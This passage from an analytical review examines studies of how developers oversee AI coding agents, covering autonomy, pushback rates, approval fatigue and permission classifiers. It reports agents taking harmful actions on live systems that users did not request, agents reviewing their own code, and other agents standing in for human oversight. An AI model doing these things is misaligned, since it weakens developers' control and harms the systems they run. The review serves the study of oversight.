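The studies' dates affect comparisons of how much code agents write more than comparisons of how often developers correct them. Huang and colleagues observed developers between August and October 2025, mostly using models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. Since then, people have given agents much larger tasks. In the first half of 2026, the share of personal-account Codex users who made at least one request that would take a person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold, by a classifier's estimate. In *SWE-chat*, the share of sessions in which AI wrote nearly all the code more than doubled in eight months. Comparing the 2025 observations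 with a company's 2026 figure for the share of its code written by AI therefore partly compares two generations of models. But the rates of pushback and interruptions in *SWE-chat* stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026, so the finding that developers keep correcting agents is much less dated.

### Incentives and framing

Vendors have an obvious reason to make their agents look autonomous. The Next Web points out that every statistic in the Codex paper comes from OpenAI, which profits if more people use the product. Two of the outside economists worked on the paper as paid contractors for the company. Yet the paper reports the modest median along with the extreme cases and warns that OpenAI isn't a typical workplace. The incentive seems to affect which numbers are in the headline more than it affects the numbers themselves.

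Causal claims deserve more suspicion. When Anthropic made auto mode the default, it reported that business customers' developers who use the mode ship about 25% more pull requests. Developers who chose the mode early may already have been more productive, so the mode itself may explain little of the difference.

Academic recruitment has its own biases, and they don't all skew the results in the same direction. Huang and colleagues emailed their survey to 4,141 GitHub users who had been active around AI-related projects, and 249 responded. That method favours enthusiasts, so it can't explain why so many respondents described close supervision. For the observations, the researchers concentrated on developers who had adopted AI tools because their workplace required it, and found 12 of the 13 through their own networks. Developers who were required to use a tool may well watch it more closely.

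The studies' framing may matter more than how they recruited participants. Huang and colleagues first concluded from their recordings and survey answers that developers control agents rather than vibe code, and then analyzed the prompts to find out how. The count of 1.8 steps per prompt comes from that second analysis, so it describes how participants controlled their agents and wasn't designed as an independent test of whether they did. Similarly, Dhanorkar and colleagues asked how developers oversee agents, which assumes that they do and makes interviewees likely to talk about oversight.

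Incentives and framing are probably not the main explanation, because the gap also appears within vendors' research and within independent research. Anthropic, a vendor, found that users make about 70% of the planning decisions in Claude Code, and the independent team at Stanford found that agents wrote nearly all of the committed code in 41% of sessions.

### Whether people grant agents too little autonomy

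Anthropic and the Stanford researchers still disagree on one point. Anthropic argues that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang", while the researchers argue that autonomy is already outpacing oversight.

Anthropic's argument has three parts. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person nearly five hours, while only one Claude Code turn in a thousand lasted more than about 42 minutes. The longest turns also lengthened smoothly across model releases, which suggests that people were learning to use abilities the models already had. Inside Anthropic, success on the hardest tasks doubled while people intervened less.

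The comparison with METR is the weakest part of Anthropic's argument. Anthropic says that the two figures are not directly comparable, and adds in a footnote that it doesn't try to reason across them, but it still concludes that together they suggest people give models less latitude than the models can handle. The five hours are human working time. An agent seven times as fast as a person would finish in about 43 minutes, which would leave almost no gap between the two figures. *SWE-chat* has the same problem when it compares a 55-minute turn with a 12-hour time horizon.

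A turn may also be short because the request was small, rather than because someone restricted the agent. In *SWE-chat*, the most common specific request is to explain existing code, at 18% of prompts, ahead of requests for new code at 12%. If the web shop's developer asks what a function does, the agent can answer in 20 seconds without needing more autonomy.

The figures from inside Anthropic can even support the opposite conclusion. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, in the middle of the period. If staff intervened less because the newer model needed less help, they were granting autonomy about as fast as the models became able to handle it, and little of the models' capacity for autonomous work was going unused.

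Anthropic has better evidence on one kind of autonomy, permission to run commands. In the experiment where paid testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, Anthropic also gave the commands to auto mode's classifier, which blocked 937 of 1,053, or 89%. These included 800 that a tester had approved. Testers blocked only 6 that the classifier had let through, so adding their review to the classifier's would have added almost nothing.

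Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was serious enough to affect a live system, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is less convincing than the experiment, because people who work on live systems may be more likely to choose manual approval, and their agents have more to damage.

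These results are fairly strong evidence that many routine permission prompts can be removed. They don't show that an agent can decide what to build, because the classifier checks whether a command is dangerous, not whether the developer wants the result. An agent could rewrite the entire tax module without running a dangerous command. Users of Claude Code seem to recognise the difference, since they rejected 39% of the plans it presented.

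Low risk is another reason to grant more autonomy. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions agents took through its API were irreversible, but the risk adds up over a long run. If the rate applied evenly, an agent that took 100 actions would have a 55% chance of taking at least one irreversible action. In practice, irreversible actions probably cluster in certain kinds of work, and many are harmless, since the category includes sending an email to a customer.

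### Whether autonomy is outpacing oversight

*SWE-chat* found that agents write nearly all of the code in a growing share of sessions. Claude Code asks a clarifying question in only about 3% of turns, and users interrupt or push back on about half. The Stanford researchers infer that agents may be gaining autonomy faster than they learn when to ask for guidance, so users have to compensate by correcting them.

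Good evidence supports the claim that users compensate. They often correct agents, and in replays of recorded sessions, agents that avoided the actions users had objected to tended to do better. There is also some evidence that these corrections don't catch everything. In the current data, commits written almost entirely by AI introduced 0.47 known security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, about four times the 0.12 in commits that people wrote alone. In the April release, the ratio was about nine.

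The claim that autonomy is outpacing oversight is harder to establish. Its first premise is about authorship, which isn't the same as autonomy.

The 3% figure also seems to include only questions asked through Claude Code's AskUserQuestion tool, which presents a question with a set of possible answers. A question written in ordinary text at the end of a turn, such as "Should I replace the library too?", may not count. This could partly explain why Anthropic found that Claude asked for clarification more often than users interrupted, at least on complex tasks, while *SWE-chat* found the reverse. Agents also ask more when there is more to decide. They asked in 6.8% of turns when the user wanted code written or restructured, and in 2.7% when the user wanted it explained or tested.

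Some "users" in these records also aren't people. In the April release, Kim and colleagues found that text from agents and tools made up more than half of the opening requests they reviewed. This text doesn't directly create false pushback, because an opening request can't be an objection. But another agent may have been giving the instructions in some of these sessions, in which case the later corrections weren't human oversight.

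The Stanford researchers also suggest that the push towards full autonomy may be counterproductive, because sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code cost a median of $2.71 per 100 committed lines, compared with $0.92 when the person and the agent both wrote some of it. Part of this difference arises because lines written by hand count towards the total but add nothing to the measured cost. If an agent costs $2 to write 100 lines and the developer adds another 100 by hand, the cost falls to $1 per 100 lines, although the agent is no cheaper and the developer has done more work.

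The best reply to the Stanford argument is that, in its own data, users kept objecting at a fairly stable rate while the share of sessions done almost entirely by AI grew. But the quality of their objections could still have declined.

Other writers focus on how little an approval may mean. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion* takes this as an admission that the human check doesn't work as designed. Thoughtworks' *Human-in-the-loop theater* warns against keeping a person in the process as an empty approval step, and Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) argues more broadly that autonomous agents strain the traditional means of human oversight. Anthropic responds by handing the check to a classifier, but the same facts could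 also support giving people fewer and better moments to intervene.

*Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy*, a November 2026 review, comes closer to the Stanford view. It concludes that human oversight becomes less reliable as agents gain autonomy, because people trust them too much, tire of approving requests and lose their skills. But its proposal includes part of what Anthropic wants. Agents would have more freedom in routine work and less in areas such as authentication and infrastructure, where people would also review changes more closely. The review acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether this would preserve productivity or whether developers would find ways around the limits.

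Anthropic and its critics agree more than their slogans suggest. In *Trustworthy agents in practice*, Anthropic concedes that agents with less oversight have more room to misread what users want. In its February study, it also recommends training models to recognise when they are uncertain and ask, which the Stanford researchers find missing. The two sides mainly disagree about whether people should give agents more freedom before the agents get better at asking.

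### Whether steering is shrinking or moving

Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey by the publisher LeadDev in which 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on agents to review code those agents wrote. A few months earlier, 12% of respondents to the survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues said they relied on another AI tool for review. One survey asked about organisations and the other about individuals, so the figures don't establish a fourfold rise. A company that sells AI code review also sponsored the LeadDev survey.

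These measures are more comparable over time:

| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Human interventions per session inside Anthropic | August to December 2025 | From 5.4 to 3.3 |
| Two-to-four-hour tasks that agents at OpenAI completed unaided | March to October 2026 | From 23% to 46% |
| Permission prompts that Claude Code users refused | Auto mode's launch to August 2026 | From 7% to 3% |
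| Turns that users interrupted or pushed back on in *SWE-chat* | January to September 2026 | Fairly stable, about half overall |
| Active Codex users who used a skill in a given week | March to June 2026 | From 5.4% to 26.6% |

Inside the AI companies, people seem to intervene less than they used to. The drop in refused prompts is harder to interpret. Users may have become less attentive, agents may have proposed fewer bad commands, or Anthropic may have counted differently the second time. *SWE-chat* shows no sign of a decline among the open-source developers it covers.

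Developers may be giving agents larger tasks, which could explain why steering falls in some places and holds steady in others. Wu and colleagues gave every agent the same tasks in *SWE-Together* and found that stronger agents needed fewer corrections. (Their simulated user couldn't interrupt the agent or edit files, so the finding covers only corrections sent as messages.) Outside such tests, people give better agents more to do. Anthropic estimates, from what freelancers charge, that the value of the average Claude Code session rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026. A developer who used to send three corrections during a small repair may now send three while the agent builds a whole feature. The rate of pushback would be the same, but the developer would be steering less for the amount of work finished.

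Developers also seem to be increasingly describing corrections to the agent instead of editing the code themselves. In *SWE-chat*, people typed more prompt text per committed line in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code than in other sessions, and the share of such sessions is growing.

It is less clear that steering has moved into planning. Dhanorkar and colleagues stress that much oversight happens before the agent starts, and Anthropic reports that users make 70% of the planning decisions in Claude Code. But neither finding shows a change over time; Anthropic's figure is a single average over seven months.

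The rise in skills is the best evidence of a move towards steering in advance. A team that writes down how its reports should look doesn't have to correct every report. Johnston and colleagues found that much of the growth came from skills that users or their organisations had written, and from plugins. Plugins are weaker evidence because many mainly connect the agent to another program. Some experienced developers would also like to be asked less often. In a survey of 21 users for *Hedwig* (2026), a paper on coding agents with adjustable autonomy, 11 preferred check-ins at important milestones and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. These are stated preferences, and the users may work differently in practice.

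Studies disagree about whether developers have shifted their steering of agents to later review. In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) followed 669 open-source developers before and after they began working with agents. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, the opposite of what one would expect if they were making up for lighter supervision earlier.

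Awan also followed 228 developers in projects with no agent activity, and their reviews changed in much the same way, so Awan attributes the lighter reviews to wider changes in software development. The comparison subtracts the change in this group from the change among developers who worked with agents. If reviews got 20% shorter among developers who worked with agents and 18% shorter among the others, agents could account for only the remaining two points. But a developer who runs an agent privately and opens the pull request personally may leave no visible trace of it. If many developers in the comparison group did this, the method would understate the agents' effect.

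The same study found that developers tested more after adopting agents and that their pull request descriptions became 77% longer. More tests could mean some checking has moved from people to software. The longer descriptions are weaker evidence of effort, because agents may have written many of them.

Companies may differ from open-source projects here. Chen and Stratton found that reviews in companies took longer and drew more comments as agents wrote more of the code. In the LeadDev survey, 45% of respondents called review capacity the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as well as human-written ones. Review can be a bottleneck even if each review gets shorter, because there are more changes to review. Half of the respondents said developers opened at least 25% more pull requests than before adopting AI tools.

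Some corrections come after the merge. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Barnett, 2026) compared 6,774 merged pull requests from five coding agents with 5,044 human ones from the same projects. The odds that someone later had to fix the change were 1.62 times as high for the agents' work. If 10% of human changes needed a fix, about 15% of the agents' would.

The same agent wrote about 70% of those later fixes. Barnett concludes that agents largely finish their own work, which is true if finishing means writing the code. But the agent would be recorded as the author of a fix even if a customer had received an invoice with the wrong month and a developer had traced the fault and told the agent exactly what to change.
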